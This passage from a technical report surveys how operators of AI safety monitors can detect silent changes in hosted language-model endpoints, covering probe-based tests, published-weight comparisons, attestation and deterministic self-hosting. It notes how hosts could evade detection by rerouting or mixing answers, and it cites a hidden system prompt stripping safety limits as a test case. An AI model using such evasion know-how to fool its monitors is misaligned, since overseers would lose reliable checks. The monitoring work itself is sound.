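Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, also accumulates e-values, but it compares short answers instead of single tokens. For each check, it sends 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The answers from one check form a fingerprint.

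For each prompt, the software compares the old answers X with the new answers Y by their energy distance:

E = 2 · avg|X − Y| − avg|X − X′| − avg|Y − Y′|

The first average is the distance between an old answer and a new one, the second is between two old answers, and the third is between two new ones. If nothing has changed, old and new answers are as far apart as two old ones, and E is close to zero. The software sums E over all prompts and runs a permutation test on the total.

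The group tested the system on models they hosted themselves, changing one thing at a time. Switching to another model family, a newer version, another engine or 8-bit weights set off an alarm at the next hourly check. The system took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. These tests cover quantization and engine changes, which TinyChange leaves out, but they include only a few examples.

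After an alarm, Stability Monitor replaces its baseline with the newest fingerprint, which works well for a public record of changes. The operator of an AI monitor should also keep the baseline from the day the monitor was validated, because its threshold was set then.

| Test | What the host must allow | Requests per check | Result in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for the first token | 10 | AUC 0.915 on TinyChange |
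| B3IT | Temperature zero and a visible first token | 15 | AUC 0.9 on the enlarged TinyChange |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary text answers | 800 | Caught four of five kinds of change at the next check, the fifth after 18 |

An earlier method needs longer texts. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each model write up to 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets, and compared features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. These features distinguished different models, but slightly different versions of the same model are much harder to tell apart. Generating the texts also costs far more than generating single tokens.

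### What logprob tracking found

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to probe 189 endpoints from ten companies once an hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year.

| Company | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
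| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

The group deliberately used a strict alarm rule for these counts. They compared the last 24 answers with the 24 before them, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' typical probabilities changed by an average factor of about 2.7. The example above had an S of 0.08, which is far too low to count. The rule could also miss slow drift, because the group compared each day's answers only with the previous day's. The endpoints may therefore have changed much more often than the table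 shows.

Some of the 37 could also be false alarms, since there was no list of real changes to check them against. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so the number of separate events may be smaller. The group asked four companies (xAI, Fireworks, Lambda and Nebius) about earlier suspected changes. None confirmed one, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

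A host can change how it runs a model even when the model's weights are public. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but their rate of suspected changes was probably higher too. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure all served closed models and the rest served open ones, the rates were about 0.3 per endpoint-year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones.

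OpenAI has the best record in the table, with no changes detected in 6.9 endpoint-years, but its endpoints may still change. If changes occurred at a rate of r per endpoint-year, the probability of seeing none in that time would be exp(−6.9r). This falls to 5% when r is 0.43, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.43 changes per endpoint-year. At that rate, a monitor would have a 35% chance of at least one change during a year of use. This limit assumes that the 19 endpoints change independently, but one update to OpenAI's software could affect many of them at once. It also covers only changes large enough to trigger the strict rule.

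Whether an endpoint changes may depend on the platform as well as the model. Between June and December 2025, the group saw a change in GPT-4o on Azure but none in the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o served by OpenAI.

### What the other two tests found

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight, or about 2.4 changed endpoints per endpoint-year. The endpoints, dates and alarm rules all differed from those in the logprob tracking, so the two rates aren't comparable, although the B3IT rate is nearly three times as high.

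The B3IT count also includes only changes where the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four. This rule filters out chance results, but it also excludes changes in the first or last days of the trial and faults that a host repairs quickly. The fault that put stray foreign characters into answers from Claude Opus 4 in August 2025 lasted about three days, so it would not have counted.

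One of the eight changes was Together AI's redirect of a Mistral model, which the company had announced in its changelog. Two more affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to a newer version that January, and the group suspects the other two hosts made a similar swap but has no confirmation.

In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared several hosts of Kimi-K2-0905, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They detected no change at Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every check at DeepInfra set off an alarm. DeepInfra may have kept changing its setup, or it may have spread requests over servers with different setups, so that any two samples differed. Either way, an operator could hardly establish a useful baseline there and would do better to choose another host before calibrating a monitor.

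Hosts have confirmed very few of the changes in these studies. Besides Together AI's announcement, the clearest case is Parasail's move to another hardware provider. The counts are good evidence that endpoints change without notice, but they are too uncertain for an operator to predict how long a particular monitor will stay the same.

### Obstacles to running the tests

Logprob tracking works on only a minority of endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues sent a request to all 813 endpoints on the aggregator OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Those 164 included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

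Some hosts also reject requests for very short answers. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests that came through OpenRouter, though not for requests to its own API. The minimum raises the yearly cost of hourly probes from $0.14 to as much as $1.70. The extra cost is small, but a new minimum like this could suddenly cause an operator's probes to return errors.

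B3IT works on more endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues tried 1,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints and found at least one border input on 73% of them. The share rose to 76% with 2,000 prompts, and to 78% when they included models that have to reason before they answer.

The same model can be testable on one platform but not on another. In an earlier search, the group found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service after 4,720 requests, but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000. They could not search for border inputs for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock, because Bedrock hides the models' reasoning, which includes the first token.

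B3IT also needs a temperature at or near zero, which newer Claude models reject. At the default temperature of 1, a tied prompt loses its sensitivity, as the figure of 160,000 answers shows. Anyone running a monitor on one of these models would have to use a test that compares larger samples of text, such as Stability Monitor's.

Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than at temperatures just above it, although theory predicts a smooth transition. He suspects that some hosts have special rules for zero but doubts that these explain the whole difference. If a monitor runs at a nonzero temperature, its operator should also send some probes at that temperature, because the host may process those requests differently.

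A host that wanted to hide a change could recognize a well-known probe such as "x" and return a stored answer. Varying the probes makes this harder, and a host caught returning stored answers would be more embarrassed than if it had admitted the update. Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable as long as hosts disclose them, and that hosts should return logprobs at least for open-weight models and older closed ones. Most trusted monitors would belong to one of these two groups.

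### Changes that the probes miss

A change to a model's weights usually affects all its answers a little, so a one-letter probe can reveal it. Other changes affect only some inputs. A stricter safety filter may block a transcript about stolen passwords but will let the letter "x" through. A very short probe also hardly uses the key-value cache, so it can miss a change in the cache's precision. An operator should include a few long probes that resemble the monitor's real work, even though they cost more.

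A fault can also affect only a small share of requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a check with 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server, and a single odd answer would rarely set off the alarm. When the fault peaked at 16%, two or three of the 15 requests would have reached a faulty server.

Tests that read only the first token miss changes that take effect later in the response. For example, a host could shorten answers at busy times by raising the probability that the model stops. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, but if a monitor writes out its reasoning before giving a score, shortening that reasoning could change the score.

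An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. New chips, a different model and an edited system prompt can all shift the same logprobs, but each affects trust in the monitor differently. Most importantly, the probes don't show whether the monitor's verdicts changed. An endpoint can fail a sensitive test even when every monitor score stays on the same side of the threshold.

### Using the monitor's own scores as a test

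Li offers a way to test the verdicts directly. He had a language model that grades answers score a fixed set of items, called anchors, that people had already labeled. Because the anchors and their labels never change, the gap between scores and labels can change only if the model, its scoring prompt or its serving setup changes. A monitor's operator could likewise rescore, on a schedule, stored transcripts known to be harmless or malicious.

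Li turns each gap into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. Suppose a monitor's scores run from 0 to 1 and fall by 0.1 on every anchor. With a moderate bet, each anchor multiplies the product by 1.05. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm and watches for changes in both directions, the product has to reach 40 to raise an alarm, which takes 76 anchors. It takes more anchors if the scores vary.

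When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, his test detected the change in all 60 runs. In another experiment, he gave the grader a stricter prompt, a change that could easily have been mistaken for a drop in answer quality. The test correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. These graders judged the quality of ordinary answers, so the success rates may not carry over to monitors that look for rare malicious acts.

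Anchors cost much more than one-token probes because the monitor has to process a whole transcript each time. An operator could send probes every hour, rescore a few anchors every day, and rescore a larger batch whenever the probes indicate a possible change.

### Stable from the start, but different from the original

All these tests compare an endpoint with its own past behavior. In *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting*, Project VAIL, which runs Stability Monitor, distinguishes stability from fidelity, which is agreement with the model maker's reference version. An endpoint can behave the same way every day and still differ from that version.

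A change test would not detect quantization that the host applied before the operator first used the monitor. The measured error rates would still be valid, because they describe the version the host serves, but evidence about the model's training and limits might apply to a different model. To check this, the operator needs a reference to compare the endpoint with, which can be the published weights if the model is open-weight.

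## Checking a hosted model against its published weights

A tester can check whether a host serves an open-weight monitor as its developer published it by running a copy of the published weights, called the reference weights, and comparing its answers with the host's. The copy has to run only during the test, so an operator can rent hardware for a few hours even if the model is too large to run every day. The copy should use the same prompt template, system prompt and sampling settings as the host. Otherwise the test will pick up those differences, and the tester will learn little about the weights.

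### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the check as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and the reference copy, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. The test needs only ordinary text from the host.

Counting identical answers doesn't work, because even one model rarely writes the same long answer twice. The test therefore measures partial similarity. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

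k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

This count is a simple string kernel, meaning a function that measures how similar two texts are. If X stands for answers from the reference copy and Y for answers from the host, the distance between the two sets is

MMD = avg k(X, X′) + avg k(Y, Y′) − 2 · avg k(X, Y)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose all answers are 50 tokens long. On average, two reference answers match at 10 positions, two host answers match at 12, and a reference answer and a host answer match at 8. The distance is 10 + 12 − (2 × 8) = 6, or 0.12 when divided by the length. If the host served the reference model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. As in logprob tracking, a permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone produces.

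Gao's group tried the test on models they had altered by quantization or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text so that a company can recognize it later. They used the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles in five languages as prompts and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. With ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

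Results varied widely around the median. At this sample size, the test could seldom distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Hosts often return text without showing how it divides into tokens, and the test loses power when the tester can compare only characters. In a character comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, the test always detected a 4-bit version but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. It detected a switch to the older Llama 3 8B in 76% of trials and a switch to the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 75%. It always detected a switch to a model from outside the Llama family. A redirect usually leads to a newer model from the same family, so a tester who wants to rule out a redirect should collect more than ten answers per prompt.

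The test can also detect fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to its prompts, so a tester doesn't have to guess what a host trained the model on. After one pass through a small set of programming examples, Llama 3 8B continued Wikipedia articles differently enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time.

### The audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights.

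| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| DeepInfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The Perplexity version's answers also varied less than the reference model's. This could come from different weights or a different sampling setting, and the test can't separate these causes.

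Passing is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Together AI passed every test although it was one of only two companies that disclosed a change likely to alter the outputs, in its case quantization. The paper doesn't say which endpoints that disclosure covered, but a test that catches 8-bit weights 7% of the time could easily have missed it. (Liang co-founded Together AI. He and his co-authors state that they didn't share the results with any host before publication.)

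The result can also depend on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia articles but failed on programming tasks and general chat. One set of prompts cost less than a dollar even on the most expensive endpoint, so an operator can afford to add a set that resembles the monitor's transcripts.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Counting matches position by position has a weakness: one missing character at the start shifts all the others. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a Mistral model on Hugging Face's hosting service. The service left out the space at the beginning of each answer, and the MMD test flagged the model in every trial. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it in 21% of trials.

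Their own test asks how predictable the host's answer is to the reference model. At each step, the reference model ranks all the tokens in its vocabulary from most to least probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a low score means a predictable answer. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from the reference copy, and calculates where the host's score falls among the others:

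r = (number of local scores below the host's + U · number equal to it) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 local answers score lower, 4 score the same, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.32.

If the host serves the reference model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. Over many prompts, the values of r are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host's model picks improbable tokens too often, too many values end up near 1. The tester sorts the n values and measures how uneven they are with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

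ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the spacing were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues also considered a host that uses a substitute for only some requests. They calculated the test's power for every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100% and averaged the results. A test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would have an average power of 0.05.

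| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test detects 8-bit weights well. The rank test was far better at detecting a hidden system prompt meant to remove a model's safety limits, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90. It also did better than the MMD test when the group swapped one model for another, and it detected fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples. These changes would undermine trust in a monitor's intentions, whereas a switch to 8 bits mainly affects its error rates.

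On commercial endpoints, the rank test raised an alarm in 96% of trials for Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but in only 31% for Gemma 2 9B at Nebius. When the reference weights ran on a different type of GPU, the alarm rate was 6% to 9%, so ordinary hardware differences had little effect. Each trial used 100 requests to the host and 10,000 short answers from the reference copy.

### Replaying tokens with a shared seed

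Both tests leave the host some room, because many different answers are consistent with one distribution. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of that room by fixing the random choices. Many inference engines choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

vᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The seed determines every gᵢ. A tester who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the host should have chosen. As noted earlier, a seed doesn't fix the arithmetic, but it leaves rounding as the only innocent reason for a difference. In the group's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

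When a token doesn't match, the method, called Token-DiFR, measures by how much the host's token lost:

δ = v(tester's token) − v(host's token)

At temperature 1, the monitor gives the digit 3 a logit of 2 and the digit 8 a logit of 1. If the seed adds 0.3 to the first and 1.2 to the second, the totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the tester expects a 3. An 8 from the host would give a δ of only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If the seed instead adds 0.9 and −0.4, the totals are 2.9 and 0.6, and an 8 would give a δ of 2.3, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The tester caps extreme values of δ and averages over many tokens.

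The tester can run the host's finished answer through the reference copy in one pass to get the logits for every position, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again.

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache, which the other studies didn't test, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A few long answers supply that many. But a monitor that replies with a single digit supplies only one token per transcript, so checking it on its real work takes hundreds or thousands of transcripts.

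The reference is partly a matter of choice. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from vLLM to Hugging Face's software changed the outputs about as much as using an 8-bit cache did, even though both programs ran the same weights at the same precision. They suggest deciding in advance how large a difference to accept, for example by measuring how much an 8-bit cache changes the reference copy's outputs and flagging any host that differs from the reference by more than that.

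At nonzero temperatures, the method requires the host to accept a seed and use a sampling procedure the tester knows. At temperature zero there is no random choice, so the method works on any open-weight endpoint that allows the setting. In November 2025 the group tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's outputs were close to the 16-bit reference. Silicon Flow's resembled an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An operator who finds a large difference should therefore compare the templates before suspecting the weights.

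### When a host mixes or reroutes answers

A host may serve a different model for some requests to save money or balance its load. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the available checks detect this kind of substitution, and how well they work when a host recognizes test requests and treats them differently.

Several popular checks already fail against a host that simply quantizes the model:

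- Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.
- Asking a model what it is produced the name of its family and developer at best. It almost never gave the correct size or precision, and a system prompt could change the answer.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a large knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.
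- Comparing answers word for word at temperature zero failed in the opposite direction, because the answers from hosts never matched the local copy's exactly, even for the correct model.

The MMD test has some power to detect 8-bit versions of larger models, but when the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would by chance. This is because the distance the test measures shrinks to q² times its full value when a share q of the answers comes from a substitute, so at 20% only 4% of the distance is left.

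Rerouting is harder to deal with, because analyzing the answers doesn't help if the test requests all went to the right model. Fixed public benchmarks are the easiest requests for a host to recognize. Partly for this reason, the rank test uses ordinary user questions and sends each one only once, although Zhu's group didn't try it against a host that knew the method. If the host supports seeds, an operator could also replay randomly chosen past monitor requests, and the host couldn't know in advance which scores the operator would check.

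According to Cai and colleagues, logprobs are the strongest evidence a host can provide through an ordinary API. But a host that reroutes test requests can return correct logprobs for those requests.

### Proofs that need the host's help

A host can give customers evidence of which model it is running by sending a fingerprint of the model's activations along with the text. In the TOPLOC scheme, the host records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and packs them into a compact code. The tester runs the reference weights on the same text and compares the resulting activations with the host's code. According to Karvonen's group, TOPLOC's standard threshold is too loose to detect small changes such as quantization.

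The group's alternative, Activation-DiFR, reduces thousands of activation values to a few by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides can generate. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. With the same type of GPU on both sides, it could reliably detect an 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B from about a third of a byte of data per token.

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but it doesn't show that the model wrote it. A host could produce an answer some other way and then run the right model over it to get a valid fingerprint. Doing so would save the host little money, but the possibility matters to an operator who worries about tampering.

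Zero-knowledge proofs give a much stronger guarantee. The host supplies a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced the output, and the customer can check it without seeing the weights. Generating these proofs has been prohibitively slow. Karvonen's group cites a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. A 2024 system would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 23 days of preparation. These figures may have improved since. The old speeds are far too slow for routine monitoring, but an auditor could still ask for a proof of one disputed single-digit score. A long transcript would presumably take longer than the short texts used in such tests.

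Trusted hardware is much cheaper. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, can run software in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed statement that includes hashes of what it loaded. Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100:

| Load | Tokens per second | Wait for the first token |
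|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 99 instead of 117 (−15%) | 71 ms instead of 65 ms (+9%) |
| 64 requests at once | 943 instead of 971 (−3%) | 79 ms instead of 68 ms (+16%) |

A busy host would therefore lose only about 3% of its output. The larger obstacle is that the host must install the hardware and agree to issue attestations.

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If it measured the weights and the inference engine, the customer can compare their hashes with those of the published files and the public source code. If the engine is proprietary, its hash shows whether the engine has changed, but not what it does. The customer has to trust the hardware's maker instead of the host.

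Components outside the sealed area can still change a monitor's score. A router might send some requests to another machine, or a filter might rewrite the transcript before the model reads it. The customer can reduce this risk if the encrypted connection ends inside the sealed area, so that nothing in between can read or alter the request. An attestation also can't show that the software works correctly. If the compiler bug that dropped Claude's most probable tokens in 2025 had occurred on attested hardware, all the hashes could still have matched.

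### Closed models

For closed models such as Claude or GPT, only the vendor and the cloud platforms that host them have reference weights. The MMD test can still compare an endpoint's current answers with those it gave on the day of validation, because the test needs only two sets of text. It can also compare two platforms that offer the same model. If their answers differ, the platforms aren't serving the model identically, but even if they agree, both may differ from the model that the vendor described in its safety tests.

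So a customer can test whether a closed monitor has changed, but can't verify that it is the model the vendor names. The customer has to trust the vendor that the published evidence about that model's training and limits applies to the one being served. The vendor could use Token-DiFR to check its own servers against its own weights, but an outsider would have to trust the vendor's report of the result.

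Attested hardware could narrow this gap by reporting a hash of the weights without revealing them. If the hash had not changed since validation, the customer would know that the weights had not changed either. If the vendor also published the hash with its safety evaluations, and the evaluators confirmed it, the customer could tell that the endpoint served the model that was evaluated.

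## Open weights on one's own hardware compared with a pinned endpoint

An operator who runs a monitor on their own machines holds the weights and decides when the software changes. Only open-weight models allow this, and the operator has to maintain every layer a vendor would otherwise maintain. A local copy isn't fixed by default, because the usual tools fetch the newest files and choose many settings automatically unless the operator specifies the versions and settings to use.

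### Freezing a self-hosted monitor

Many developers publish open weights on Hugging Face, a site that keeps each model's files in a repository with a record of every version. The procedure from there is:

1. Download one fixed revision. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, a branch name such as "main" points to a commit hash, a code of 40 characters that identifies one version. The branch can point to a newer version later, so the operator should request the hash itself.
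2. Hash every file and store the list of hashes somewhere else. The command hf cache verify, which Open Skill Index's *hf-cli* describes, checks a downloaded revision against its checksums. The operator's own list still works if the repository disappears.
3. Keep at least two copies, make them read-only, and start the engine from a local folder. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* notes that repeating a download into the same folder replaces any files that have changed.
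4. Fix the tokenizer and the prompt template. If the template inserts today's date, as the one for Llama 3.2 does, replace the date with a constant.
5. Save the inference engine as a container image, a package that holds the program and the libraries it needs. Identify the image by its hash, because a tag such as "latest" works like an alias.
6. Record the precision, the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the driver version, and keep them the same. The driver belongs to the machine, not the container, so a routine system update can change it.
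7. Switch on batch-invariant inference if the engine offers it.
8. Store test inputs with their expected scores, and rerun them at every restart.

Many of these settings have defaults that leave the choice to the software. The documentation of vLLM lists the following:

| Option | What vLLM does if the operator leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Model | Loads Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model |
| Revision of weights, code and tokenizer | Uses the repository's default version |
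| Data type | Runs BF16 models in BF16, but 32-bit models at 16 bits |
| Quantization | Follows the model's configuration file |
| Generation settings | Loads the developer's settings from the model's folder |
| Attention backend | Chooses one automatically |

Because of the first default, if an edit to the start-up script deleted the model's name, the server would start without an error and run a much weaker model. The responses might still show the expected name, because vLLM returns whatever name the operator has assigned to the server, for example "monitor". Even on the operator's own machines, then, file hashes and stored tests are better evidence of which model is running than its name.

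Each part of the procedure secures a different degree of sameness:

| Part of the procedure | What it secures |
|---|---|
| Fixed revision, hashes and local copies | The same weights |
| Fixed tokenizer, template, engine, driver, precision and GPUs | The same output distribution, apart from small effects of server load |
| Batch-invariant inference | The same text for the same request, on that hardware and software |
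| Stored tests | Nothing by themselves, but they show whether the rest is working |

Restarts need a test because, as Blagojevich and Sunderland found, two launches with identical settings can give different decisions. If something has changed a share p of the monitor's scores, n stored inputs have this chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a change affects 1% of inputs, a test set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected input. The set should include long transcripts and some that score close to the threshold. If batch-invariant inference is on, every logprob should match its stored value exactly, so any mismatch is a reason to investigate. Otherwise, the operator has to allow for the usual variation in logprobs between runs.

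### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Running a model on one's own hardware doesn't make it deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab points out that outputs from vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine, vary at temperature zero even on a user's own machine. Both engines now offer a mode that removes the effect of batch size described earlier.

An operator turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode by setting the environment variable VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the mode beta. The mode needs an Nvidia GPU with compute capability 8.0 or higher, or one of several AMD and Intel chips. An older release of vLLM required capability 9.0, which meant an H100 or newer. An operator who froze that release on an older GPU can't use the mode without updating the engine, and the update would itself be a serving change.

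In SGLang, the operator turns on deterministic inference with a flag at launch. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also includes tests that send the same prompt in batches of different sizes, with different shared openings, and with and without cached results. Each test should report only one unique output. The operator should name the attention backend explicitly, because the automatic choice depends on the hardware. According to a newer version of the page, SGLang picks one backend on H100-generation GPUs and another on Blackwell GPUs, so replacing a GPU could also change the backend.

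vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version, even with these modes on.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how well the modes work inside one installation. They ran the same text through each engine in four ways that should make no difference:

- alone or alongside other requests
- with the prompt processed whole or in pieces
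- with tokens read in as input or generated one at a time
- with or without cached results from an earlier request

They then checked whether the full list of logits matched to the last bit. The table shows the totals across all four kinds of test.

| Engine and attention backend | Llama 3.1 8B: matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B: matches out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
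| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

On the Llama model, three of the four deterministic setups matched every time. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between tokens read in as input and tokens generated one at a time. On the Gemma model, all four setups had mismatches in every kind of test. Part of the reason is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby tokens. How FlashAttention 3 handles this depends on the longest text in the batch, so a long transcript from another customer or agent can change the calculation. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3. An operator should choose a monitor from that list where possible and still test it.

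A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a score. But two of the four tests closely resemble a monitor's normal work, because transcripts are long enough for the engine to process in pieces, and every request starts with the same instructions, which the engine can reuse from its cache.

Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine whose source code is public. They proved mathematically that its outputs don't depend on scheduling or caching, given some assumptions about the compiler and the GPU. It runs on only one GPU so far. They also note that determinism doesn't imply correctness, since an engine that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

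*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang's outputs at temperatures above zero changed, even with a seed fixing the random choices, whenever another request in the batch used temperature zero or a top-p limit. A monitor should therefore have its own server, with the same sampling settings for every request.

### What determinism costs and gains

Measurements of the slowdown differ widely. SGLang's developers report an average of about 34% with the two faster attention backends (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). *BlockLock* (2026) finds that vLLM's mode more than doubles the time. The table also includes the results from Xin and colleagues and the Rane result mentioned earlier.

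| Source | Engine | Model and hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rane | vLLM | Qwen, 4 billion parameters, one GPU | about 4% |
| LMSYS | SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 24% to 55% |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama 3.1 8B, one H100 | 39% to 49% |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B | more than 100% |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B, four H100s | 1.6 to 6.3 times the default time per token |
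| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B, four H100s | 2.8 to 10.3 times the default time per token |

The highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them, so the queue kept growing. Still, determinism slows a small model on one GPU much less than it slows a large model spread over four.

Two research systems reduce the overhead. Detent keeps the engine's fast kernels and fixes only the few values that make it switch between them, which takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the default time per token. BlockLock fixes the shape of each batch instead of rewriting the kernels, with an overhead of 5% to 7%. An operator with light traffic can get much of the same effect by sending the monitor one transcript at a time with caching off.

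In return, the operator gets repeatability. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the same 1,319 math problems at three levels of server load. With SGLang's default settings, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while with its deterministic mode neither changed on any problem. Accuracy was about 94% either way, so an operator who cares only about error rates can leave the mode off. An operator who must replay a disputed decision for an auditor needs it, because the auditor could then rerun the request on the same kind of machine and expect identical output.

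Shared hosts have a good reason not to offer determinism, because one customer's monitor would slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that if one request in a batch requires determinism, the whole batch has to use slower kernels, and throughput falls by 56%.

### Four ways to run a monitor

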